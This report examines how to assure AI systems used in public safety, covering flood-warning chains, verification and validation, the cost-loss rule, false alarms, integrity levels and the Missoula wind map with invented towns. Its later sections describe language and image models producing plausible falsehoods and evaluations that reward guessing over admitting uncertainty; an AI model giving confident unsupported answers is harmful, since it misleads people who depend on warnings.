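# Assurance Requirements for AI in High-Consequence Public Safety Applications

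## Public safety AI and the terms used to assess it

Public safety AI is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by organizations that protect people in emergencies: weather services, emergency managers, police and fire departments, and the centers that answer 911 calls in the United States. They use it to forecast storms and floods, detect fires or weapons, sort telephone calls, and write or translate warnings. Many of these are high-consequence applications, in which a wrong or missing output can contribute to death, serious injury or large-scale damage. An agency that relies on such a system needs well-grounded confidence in it, which engineers call assurance. Much of the vocabulary of assurance comes from industries older than AI. Weather services have their own terms, which overlap with these in confusing ways.

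### One flash-flood warning

A warning chain runs from observation through forecast, decision, message and delivery to protective action. Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues (2023), in *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain*, draw it as a row of mountains joined by bridges. The mountains are capabilities such as forecasting, and the bridges are the handovers of information between the people who have those capabilities. If a bridge fails, they write, the best possible forecast is "essentially useless". A United Nations working group on disaster terminology took a similar view, that the failure of one component can cause a whole early warning system to fail.

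In a hypothetical example, a storm is passing over a town on a creek. Radar estimates the rain over the whole area. Gauges measure it more accurately, but only at single points, and satellites give a rougher estimate for places that have neither. *Severe Weather 101*, an introduction by the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes how the laboratory's Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor system combines such data into a rainfall map. A companion system, FLASH, uses the map to produce flood forecasts as often as every two minutes.

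A forecaster then has to decide whether to issue a warning. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning Operations Methodology* (2019), a job aid for US forecasters, tells them to look at soil and terrain, choose a source of rainfall data and check it against gauges. They then compare the rainfall with flash flood guidance, the amount of rain that would start a flood in a given basin in a given time. Suppose the guidance for the creek is 2.0 inches in an hour and the radar estimate is 1.8 inches. The ratio is 90%, below the 100% that indicates flash flooding. But nearby gauges show that the radar estimate is too low by a factor of 1.2. The corrected estimate is 2.16 inches and the ratio is 108%, so the forecaster draws a warning area around the creek and sets the warning to last at least three hours.

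Under the National Weather Service's *Impact-Based Warnings*, a flash flood warning sets off alerts on mobile phones only if the forecaster tags its damage threat as "considerable" or "catastrophic". Most warnings carry neither tag. If the forecaster chooses "considerable", the National Weather Service sends a message of up to 360 characters to a federal alerting system, and wireless carriers broadcast it. Local officials can use the same system. In an example from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, sensors in a Boulder County creek detect fast-rising water, the weather service issues its warning, and the county's emergency coordinator writes a separate alert. Residents must then read the message, believe it and move to safety.

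AI can be used at nearly all of these steps. An AI weather model can forecast rainfall hours ahead, and an image detector can monitor the camera feed from a low road crossing. *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes "intelligent advisors" for forecasters that combine a model that interprets radar and satellite images, a language model that drafts bulletins, and a tool that retrieves the agency's protocols and past cases.

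A generative model can write a public warning, translate it or draw a map to go with it. Florida's BEACON system scans text about an emergency and turns it into radio and television broadcasts in English and Spanish (WLRN, *Florida rolls out AI-generated public safety messaging system*, 2024). AI can also handle some of the calls that come in once streets flood. In San Diego County, an AI tool now answers the sheriff's non-emergency line, identifies the caller's request and routes the call (Figueroa, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, 2026). Calls it cannot place join the queue for a dispatcher, and dispatchers still answer every 911 call.

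### How each kind of system produces its output

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and assigns each cell a temperature, pressure, wind and moisture level estimated from observations. It uses the equations of fluid motion to compute these values a few minutes later, then repeats the step until it reaches the forecast time. Its errors come from inaccurate starting values and from having to approximate anything too small for the grid, such as individual storm clouds.

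An AI weather model produces the same kind of map using a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Developers adjust the numbers inside the network until, given the atmosphere at one moment, it closely predicts the atmosphere some hours later (typically six). To make a forecast, they give it the present state and feed each result back in as the next starting point. The record of past weather comes partly from physics-based models, so the two kinds of model are less independent than they look. In CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, a scientist at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, credits much of the AI models' skill to data that came largely from the older systems.

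Once trained, an AI weather model often needs far less computing power to run. However, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, says in *Artificial intelligence* that such models may perform less well where observations are sparse, in rare events, and in conditions unlike their training data, and that some of their outputs may be physically inconsistent.

An image detector identifies what is already in a picture. Developers train it on pictures that people have labeled, for instance "dry road" and "water over road". It gives each new picture a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an alarm sounds. At a threshold of 0.9, no alarm sounds for puddles or for some real floods, such as those at night or seen through rain on the lens. At 0.5, the detector catches more of the floods, but crews also go out to look at puddles.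 An undetected flood is called a miss, and an alarm over a puddle is called a false alarm. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

A generative model produces new text, images or sound. A language model generates text by using the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picking one, adding it and repeating the process. If a draft warning so far reads "Avoid the bridge on", the model will add a street name that fits the sentence. If its source material does not identify the flooded street, the name may look ordinary but be wrong. Such plausible but unsupported output is usually called hallucination. An image generator can likewise produce a convincing flood map that is not based on rainfall data.

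Call-sorting tools usually combine software that turns speech into text with a model that then assigns the call to a category. According to the sheriff's office, the San Diego tool analyzes the caller's whole statement instead of searching for keywords, and may ask follow-up questions. Call-sorting tools choose where to send a call, so their typical fault is placing a caller in the wrong queue.

An agency that announces it has "tested its AI" has told the public very little, because different systems fail in different ways and need different tests. A weather model can forecast a plausible storm over the wrong valley, a detector can fail to raise an alarm, and a translation model can turn an order to leave into advice to stay alert. Comparing forecasts with observed rain can reveal the first error, but finding the translation error requires something else, such as a bilingual reviewer.

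These tools are also at very different stages of adoption. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the national weather services of Germany, Canada and the United States use AI weather models daily, but WMO describes many applications for forecasting the next few hours, or weeks and months ahead, as still being tested. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure does not separate centers that depend on a tool from those only evaluating one. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that the maker of one call-sorting tool claims a presence in about 15 states.

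MeriTalk's *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps* cites a US Government Accountability Office count of AI translation at 36 local weather offices and the National Hurricane Center, in five languages. The use of chatbots for drafting is harder to measure. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit it, but most experts think it is pervasive anyway. The use of detectors is even harder to measure because the figures tend to describe single deployments. For example, Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) reports that one tool that picks fire dispatches out of radio traffic covers about 400 active feeds, but this figure does not show how many agencies use image detectors.

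### Hazard, harm, risk, error and failure

In the creek example, the hazard is the flood. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary* (2024), which grew out of the project that Hoffmann and colleagues describe, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Harm is the death, injury or damage that actually results, which the glossary calls "impact".

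Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. The United Nations defines disaster risk as a function of the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and their capacity to cope. Suppose a creek has a 2% chance in any year of flooding its lowest street, 300 people live there, and such a flood would kill one in a hundred of those still at home. The expected toll is 0.02 × 300 × 0.01, or 0.06 deaths a year. A warning that gets 200 of the residents out in time cuts the toll to 0.02 deaths a year, even though the hazard stays the same.

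An error is a difference between a value and the correct one. The radar estimate of 1.8 inches, when about 2.16 had fallen, was an error. A failure occurs when a system does not do what people need it to do. There has been no failure in the example so far, because the forecaster checked the gauges and corrected the estimate. Without the gauges, the ratio would have stayed at 90% and the creek would have flooded with no warning issued. The same error would then have become a failure of the whole chain.

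A failure mode is a way a system can fail, not a single occasion when it did. Here, one might be that radar underestimates warm tropical rain and no gauge is close enough to reveal the error. That failure mode existed long before the flood, even in dry weather, and an engineer could have recorded it years earlier. The chain can also fail without an error in any part of it. For example, the forecaster measures the rain correctly and issues an ordinary warning without a damage tag. Under the rules, that warning does not trigger phone alerts, so the people on the lowest street stay asleep.

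### The two meanings of "verification"

In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specified requirements. In meteorology, it means comparing forecasts with what happened, and the *Warning Value Chain Glossary* gives only this meaning. "Forecast verification" is a safer term for the meteorological sense. WMO calls rigorous verification essential before services put AI products into operation, and goes on to forecast skill, physical consistency and robustness across regions and events. These overlap only partly with tests against a specification, but an engineer could easily read "verification" there as a demand for such tests.

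Suppose a county buys a flood-forecasting system under a contract with 40 requirements, such as producing a new forecast every ten minutes, continuing to run if one radar fails, and recording every input. Engineers test the system and find that it meets all 40. Meteorologists then run it on ten past floods and find that it forecast four. The system has passed engineering verification despite doing badly in forecast verification, because none of the requirements covered how many floods it should forecast.

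A system can also forecast well but breach its contract. A rival system forecasts nine of the ten floods using archived data, but on the test bench it stops whenever a radar feed drops out, which the contract prohibits. Feeds are likely to drop out during a severe storm. The comparison with past floods could not expose this fault because the archived data had no gaps. The two checks overlap only where a requirement sets a forecast score, such as eight floods in ten. Forecast verification then supplies the evidence for that requirement, and engineers check the other 39.

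Both can still leave users without what they need. Validation therefore checks whether a system, as specified, serves its users in its real setting. WDRB, a Kentucky television station, quotes an estimate that the forecast location of a thunderstorm can be off by 25 to 50 miles, which could be two or three river basins. A forecast with that error would still meet a requirement for accurate average rainfall across a region a hundred miles wide, but it would not help a forecaster decide which creek needs a warning.

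The US weather service's AI translates a warning in about a minute, but the Government Accountability Office found that the public has trouble locating the translations, MeriTalk reports, because they are on a separate site behind several drop-down menus. An accurate translation would meet a requirement for speed and wording but fail validation if a Vietnamese speaker in danger could not find it.

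### Assurance, accuracy and trust

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The stated use matters because the same rainfall model might be good enough for planning tomorrow's shifts but not for deciding which street to evacuate. Others need to be able to examine the evidence because a county cannot check a vendor's private tests, even if those tests satisfy the vendor. In many safety-critical industries, developers present their evidence and reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that outsiders can challenge.

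Accuracy is a narrower term than assurance. It refers to the size of the errors in a set of forecasts, usually in the units of the thing forecast, such as an average error of 0.3 inches over 500 storms. This figure is useful evidence, but it does not cover storms unlike those 500 or times when the data feed fails. Assurance also does not always require high accuracy. A float switch that sounds a siren when a creek reaches a set level is crude, but if engineers know how far off it can be and have set the level low enough to allow for that, the county may have better grounds for relying on it than on a sophisticated model that nobody outside the company has examined.

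Trust is an attitude of users. Grist notes that emergency managers like to call it their currency, and residents may not act on a warning they do not trust. But people can trust a system without evidence that it works, or distrust a sound one after two false alarms. For its radio tool, Google reports that the word error rate on badly degraded audio fell from 38% to about 22%, and that volunteers' satisfaction with transcription rose from 35.3% to 92.3%. The first figure measures accuracy, and the second measures an attitude close to trust. Assurance would require other evidence, such as a count of the fire dispatches the tool failed to flag over a whole season and an explanation of who would have caught them.

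## Why the consequences of failure set the requirements

The amount of evidence an agency should demand before relying on a system depends on the harm its errors could cause, as well as on the software itself. Testing takes money and months, but it can expose faults before anyone gets hurt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has a serious hidden fault, and a test would be sure to find it. If the fault would cost the owner $500 in refunds, the test is worth at most $50. If it would cause $10 million of flood damage, the test is worth up to $1 million.

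### One error rate, two systems

If a caption generator and a flood warning system each make 10,000 decisions a year and get 1% of them wrong, each makes 100 errors a year. The caption generator's errors appear beside the photographs, so readers can see them and the site's owner can correct each one in a minute.

The flood system decides whether to warn for each of 500 creeks on 20 storm days a year, which makes 10,000 decisions. If 100 of them are wrong, the error rate is 1%. If 90 of those errors are unnecessary warnings and ten are missed floods, the harm depends on where the missed floods happen. On a street like the lowest one in the earlier creek example, a warning cuts the expected deaths in a flood from three to one, so ten missed floods on such streets would lead to about 20 deaths a year that warnings would have prevented. If all 100 errors were unnecessary warnings, the error rate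 would be the same, but nobody would die for lack of a warning. A vendor could truthfully claim 99% accuracy in either case.

The severity of a failure and the number of people exposed to it account for much of the difference between the two systems. Reversibility also matters, because an agency can reopen a road it closed by mistake but cannot undo a drowning. The time available to correct an error matters too. A wrong caption can wait a week for correction, but a creek can flood a street within an hour of heavy rain.

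The last factor is whether users can check the output. Someone reading a caption can compare it with the photograph, but a resident asleep on the lowest street has nothing to compare a warning with and, if no warning comes, does not know there is anything to check. This factor can matter more than the severity of the error. A forecaster will discard a rainfall map that shows 40 inches in an hour, so that error may do less harm than a plausible one of half an inch.

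### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies protective action. Let C be the cost of the action, A the loss it would avoid, and p the probability of the hazard. Acting always costs C, while not acting costs p × A on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × A is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/A. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* gives the same threshold, the ratio of cost to loss, for the case in which protection avoids the whole loss. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use a ratio of one tenth, so their user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

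For severe hazards the threshold can be much lower. Suppose a hospital can put up flood barriers for $20,000 to avoid $1,000,000 of damage. Its threshold is 20,000/1,000,000, or 2%, so it should put the barriers up on days when the true frequency of flooding is 4%. If the model forecasts 1% on those days, the hospital will leave the barriers in storage.

CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, counts the cost of protection, C, for every hit and every false alarm, and the full loss for every miss. Over 100 such days there will be about four floods. Putting up the barriers every time costs 100 × $20,000, or $2 million, and never putting them up costs 4 × $1,000,000, or $4 million. The model's error costs the hospital an average of $20,000 on each of these days. Putting up the barriers every time also produces 96 false alarms for every four hits, so a high share of false alarms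 does not in itself prove that a warning policy is bad.

An error of three percentage points would look small in a table of average errors, and it would make no difference to a concert organizer who cancels only when the chance of rain exceeds 50%. But it is costly for the hospital because it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the hospital's threshold for acting. The opposite error, a forecast of 4% when the truth is 1%, would lead the hospital to spend $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, which wastes half as much as the first error. Calibration requirements should therefore be strictest around the probabilities at which users act.

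The rule is limited because it assumes that the user cares only about average cost and that damage is all or nothing. A hospital that would have to close after a single $1 million loss has good reason to act at probabilities below 2%. A public agency also has to decide how to count deaths, either by giving them a monetary value or by setting a separate limit on them. People seem to adjust their thresholds to what is at stake. In a live exercise that Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) ran at the European weather center, participants generally left a campsite at lower probabilities than they went to the beach.

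### Why most alarms for rare events are false

A detector that examines 1,000,000 objects a day and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 produces ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one real weapon comes past in that year and the detector catches it, one alarm in 3,651 is real and 99.97% are false. A detector with a tenth of the false alarms would still raise 365 for each weapon. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 365 million objects for half of the alarms to be real.

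The false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm, is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false. Here the rate is 0.001% and the ratio is 99.97%. A vendor can truthfully advertise the rate, but the ratio matters more to the guards who respond to the alarms.

Whether such a detector is worth having depends on how people respond to each alarm. Suppose a guard checks the picture first, which takes a minute and costs about a dollar. By the cost-loss rule, the check is worthwhile if finding the weapon avoids a loss of more than $3,651, and ten checks a day are manageable. Sending armed officers to every alarm would expose thousands of innocent people a year to a dangerous encounter like the one that followed a mistaken weapon alert at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. An agency that wants to dispatch officers automatically therefore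 needs evidence of a far lower false alarm rate than one that has a guard check each alarm first. Both agencies also need to know how often the detector misses a weapon, but one weapon a year is far too few to measure that.

### Whether false alarms weaken the response

The hospital's calculations included only the cost of the barriers for each false alarm. False alarms would do more harm than that if they also led people to ignore the next warning, an effect that researchers call "crying wolf." Most of the research on this effect concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

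Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. They used data on a large number of real casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings.

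Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring behavior by interviewing residents within a month of a severe weather event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. If the estimate is per percentage point, a ratio ten points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking action. Yet almost 65% of residents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%. A county's actual ratio did not predict how high residents thought it was, and this perception did not predict whether they took protective action. The researchers urged significant caution about the result.

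Four later surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual share of warnings that were false in a county did not predict whether people reported taking protective action. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to report having acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. One possible reason is that people who follow warnings closely both notice the false alarms and take shelter.

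Experiments can rule out differences between places, but they involve artificial decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. They followed the advice less often when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues note that lowering the proportion of false alarms in the same research did not significantly improve compliance.

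Studies of floods in Japan disagree in much the same way. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, looked at 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods and found more deaths and injuries where the false alarm ratio was higher. However, they had ratios for only four prefectures and gave every municipality its prefecture's ratio, so anything else that differed between the prefectures could account for the result. They also used ratios from the 2018 floods themselves as a proxy for those of earlier warnings.

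Two surveys instead examined beliefs about how common false alarms are. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) found that these beliefs had no significant effect on what 419 residents of Chiba did during a 2023 storm. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 997 people in Kyushu and found that those who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a flood did not arrive. As in the American surveys, beliefs about the false alarm ratio were not significantly related to the actual ratio.

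Casualty data suggest that false alarms may lead to deaths, but there is only weak evidence for the usual explanation, that people keep track of false alarms and stop trusting warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the statistics do not capture. An agency would be unwise to assume that false alarms are harmless or to withhold a justified warning for fear of causing one.

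Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, show how the cost-loss rule changes if compliance depends on false alarms. They add the share of people who comply with a warning to the rule and assume, for simplicity, that every forecast probability is equally common. The best threshold is still the cost-loss ratio if compliance is constant, but it is higher if more false alarms reduce compliance. With the hospital's ratio of 2%, their formula implies that a person who always complies benefits less than 1% more from warnings issued at a 2% probability than from warnings issued at 10%. A fall in compliance from 55% to 50% would more than cancel that gain. Real forecast probabilities cluster near zero, so the numbers for an actual hazard would differ.

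False alarms take up people's time even if everyone keeps heeding warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. Forecasters can reduce this time by requiring stronger signs before they warn, but they will then miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters did raise their threshold while their skill stayed the same. By Simmons and Sutter's estimates, trading false alarms for misses in this way would not reduce casualties. Reducing deaths would require better forecasts or a better response.

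### Failure-rate targets from industrial safety

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants also start from consequences and quantify them. Their main standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic safety systems. Ladkin (2008) notes that Britain's safety regulator uses the standard to judge whether a system has reduced risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. Lawmakers apply the same idea more loosely when they sort AI uses into risk classes.

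The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. The bands limit the probability of failing when needed for systems that have to act once a year or less, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for systems that act more often or all the time. PR electronics, a manufacturer of industrial instruments, gives the bands as follows.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
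|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

In the middle column, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands and SIL 4 at most one in 10,000. To choose a level, engineers divide the rate of harmful events they can tolerate by the rate at which the system has to act, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* explains. Suppose a creek floods once every five years and the county will tolerate one flood without a siren every 1,000 years. The siren may then fail in at most 0.5% of floods (0.001/0.2), which calls for SIL 2.

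This works for the siren, its water-level switch and its battery. It fits a forecast poorly, partly because failure is harder to identify. The siren either sounds or does not, but one day's outcome cannot show whether a forecast of a 30% chance of flooding was right. That takes a long series of such forecasts.

Learned models also fail for different reasons than hardware does. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6 (2024)*, a set of workshop slides, quantifies random hardware failures, such as a stuck valve, which regular tests reveal. A trained weather model does not wear out, but if it underestimates a certain kind of storm, it will do so every time that kind of storm occurs. Repeating last year's test on the same storms will not expose a fault it missed. IEC 61508 covers design faults through rules on how to develop a system, but these rules do not provide a failure rate for a learned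 model.

The bands also don't account for how predictable the hazard is. US forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, so their warnings fail on about 30% of demands. That is three times the upper limit for SIL 1, but it would be absurd to switch the service off for that reason. Japan's flood warnings detected 95% of floods in 2017, according to Kotani and colleagues, which would put them within SIL 1, yet 59% of the warnings were false alarms. The bands count only dangerous failures, so even a siren that sounded constantly would do very well on them. An agency can set integrity levels for the equipment that carries a warning, but it needs separate targets for misses, false alarms and calibration in the forecast.

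### The comparison with present practice

A serious objection to demanding all this of AI is that the people and machines now doing the work also fail. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency meant to run an internal drill but told the whole state that a ballistic missile was inbound and that this was not a drill. The agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 to send a correction through the alerting systems, according to *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the employee who sent the alert believed the threat was real, and that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm the alert. Many calls to 911 did not get through in the aftermath, according to NPSTC's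 *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

Smaller errors are probably more typical. Denver7's *Denver 911 investigates why a localized emergency alert was mistakenly pushed citywide* describes an "all clear" that was meant for a small area but went to the whole city, confusing residents who had not received the original alert. It was the second such error in a year. The city's 911 director traced the first to the vendor's software but did not yet know whether a technical fault or a person had caused the second. He said the system requires "near-perfect precision by the user".

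On this view, an agency should ask whether an AI tool is better than what it has now, and count the lives lost while it waits. Suppose present practice misses 30 floods in 100, a new tool would miss 20, and each missed flood kills two people. Refusing the tool would then mean 20 more deaths for every 100 floods. Better tools can bring real gains. After Japan's weather agency improved the rainfall measures used for its flood warnings, among other changes, the share of floods detected rose from 80% in 2012 to 95% in 2017, while the share of warnings followed by a flood rose from 17% to 41%. Extra warning time also has value, since research summarized by Black and Ashley (2011) found that tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties.

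The objection is right that a tool should be compared with current practice. A tool that misses one flood in five may be well worth using if forecasters now miss one in three, and an agency that rejects it for being imperfect should have to justify current practice with figures. The agency should also consider the harm that delay could cause when it decides how long to test. A limited first use can shorten the wait. For instance, forecasters could let the tool suggest extra warnings but not cancel any of their own. The tool then could not directly cause a missed flood, though it might add false alarms.

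But the claim that an AI tool is "better than present practice" needs evidence, and the agency has to measure both the tool and present practice on the same events. Often it will lack a record of its own performance. Kotani and colleagues found almost no open data on past hits and misses for Japanese warnings, even though Japan has an advanced weather service. The agency should also compare the tool with present practice after cheap repairs. The FCC's investigators concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both Hawaii's false alert and the delay in correcting it. If one person at an agency could still send alerts unchecked, an AI tool that drafted them would not fix that weakness.

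Average accuracy can also improve while the worst failures become larger. Suppose the forecasters in 100 counties each miss 10% of major storms, independently of one another. When a storm covers all 100 counties, about ten will get no warning, and it is very unlikely that more than 25 will get none. If all the counties switch to one shared model that misses only 5% of storms, but misses them in every county at once, each county's record improves, and an evaluation of one county at a time would find only that improvement. Yet in one storm out of 20, all 100 counties would go unwarned, and none would have crews ready to send to its neighbors.

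## What a visible error shows about a system

Few agencies publish records of their misses and false alarms, so outsiders tend to judge a system by the errors they see. In January 2026, they saw a weather map of Idaho with invented towns. The map hurt nobody, and people have disagreed about what it shows about the system.

### The Missoula wind map

On January 3, 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would escape the larger gusts. Neither place exists. Mellen's Washington Post article *‘Whata Bod’* reports that a handful of other places on the map were also fictitious and that the map contained geographical errors and misspellings.

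The post came down on Monday, January 5, the day the Post asked officials about it. A spokeswoman said that a local office had used AI to make a base map for forecast information, that the map "inadvertently displayed illegible city names", and that the office had quickly corrected it. But the names were legible, and the correction took two days. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* says the replacement still seemed to be AI-generated but had fewer errors.

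The agency told reporters it rarely uses AI for public-facing content but does not prohibit it. John Sokich, who retired in 2025 after 45 years there, told Mellen that the agency's policy is to label experimental products and that it has a rigorous process for testing them before operational use. The Missoula map had no such label, which he thought was "just an oversight".

Less than six weeks earlier, on November 25, 2025, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a similar graphic, a wind map with misspelled place names and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model. The logo suggests that the image came from Gemini, but the agency did not confirm that the office had used generative AI. According to Gizmodo, the image was still online after the Missoula post was taken down.

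### Why generators produce plausible falsehoods

Most theories of hallucination concern language models. Developers first train such a model to predict text from a huge collection of writing, which is called pretraining. They then adjust it to give more useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even if everything in the collection is true.

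Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the model to sort it: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods, because writing means choosing among the same candidates. The result is a lower limit on the share of false output:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

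V is the number of valid answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibration at the cutoff. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.5%. If the model misjudges whether an answer is valid 10% of the time and δ is 1%, at least 20% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 18%, of the answers it gives will be false.

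Models make few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because the training text repeats them so often. It presumably mentions a small settlement in Idaho far less often, so a model is more likely to get facts about the settlement wrong.

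The limits in earlier versions of this theory shrank as the training text grew, so enough text might have ended hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) instead ties hallucination to a model's ability to produce novel output, calling them "two sides of the same coin" under the theory's assumptions. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid the problem, but it could not draft a warning about a new flood.

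The second stage of training should teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests reward guessing. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, so the model would score higher by declining to answer. Under that penalty, guessing is better than declining only when the model's confidence is above 75%, a threshold that works much like the cost-loss ratio.

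Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers, and declined to reply if they were inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but also the number of right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

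Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline all others. Both claims can be true, because a system that declines often enough makes no errors but leaves more of the work undone.

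Current measurements show the same trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions in fields such as law and health. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals combined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The lowest was 28% when the benchmark started in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but the questions have changed since.

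A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model answers many questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46. It therefore gets 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 59% right and about 5% wrong. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate in September 2026 was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The benchmark does not cover maps or warnings, so none of these figures gives an error rate for them.

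Image generators can also learn to draw symbols clearly without learning the rules for combining them. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, trained small diffusion models on pictures of 16 parentheses that always contained an even number of each kind. The models soon drew clear parentheses, but half of their pictures broke the rule, as they would by chance. Models trained on pictures of eight parentheses eventually memorized training pictures and still broke the rule a quarter of the time.

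The researchers found that the network generated each symbol mainly from the pixels around it, with little influence from the other symbols. It could therefore draw every letter well and still produce a nonsense word. "Orangeotild" looks like an error of this kind, though the agency did not identify the tool it used, and commercial generators are much larger than these test models. An image generator also has no obvious way to decline, as a language model can by writing "I don't know". When asked for a map with towns on it, it more or less has to put something where the labels go.

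Polished maps can hide faults. Participants in *Generative AI in Map-Making* (2025) found wrong shapes and connections in generated maps, but for one modern Swiss style, even experienced cartographers struggled to identify the generated maps consistently. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) compared generated street scenes with photographs of 112 real street blocks. A standard score for how well an image matches its prompt was almost useless for telling whether the image resembled the right block.

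*Agentic Hazard Mapper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between tools that generate pixels and tools in which a language model operates mapping software on real geographic data. The second approach reduces the risk of invented geography because the place names come from the data, and it would probably have prevented the Missoula error.

### From one error to a failure mode

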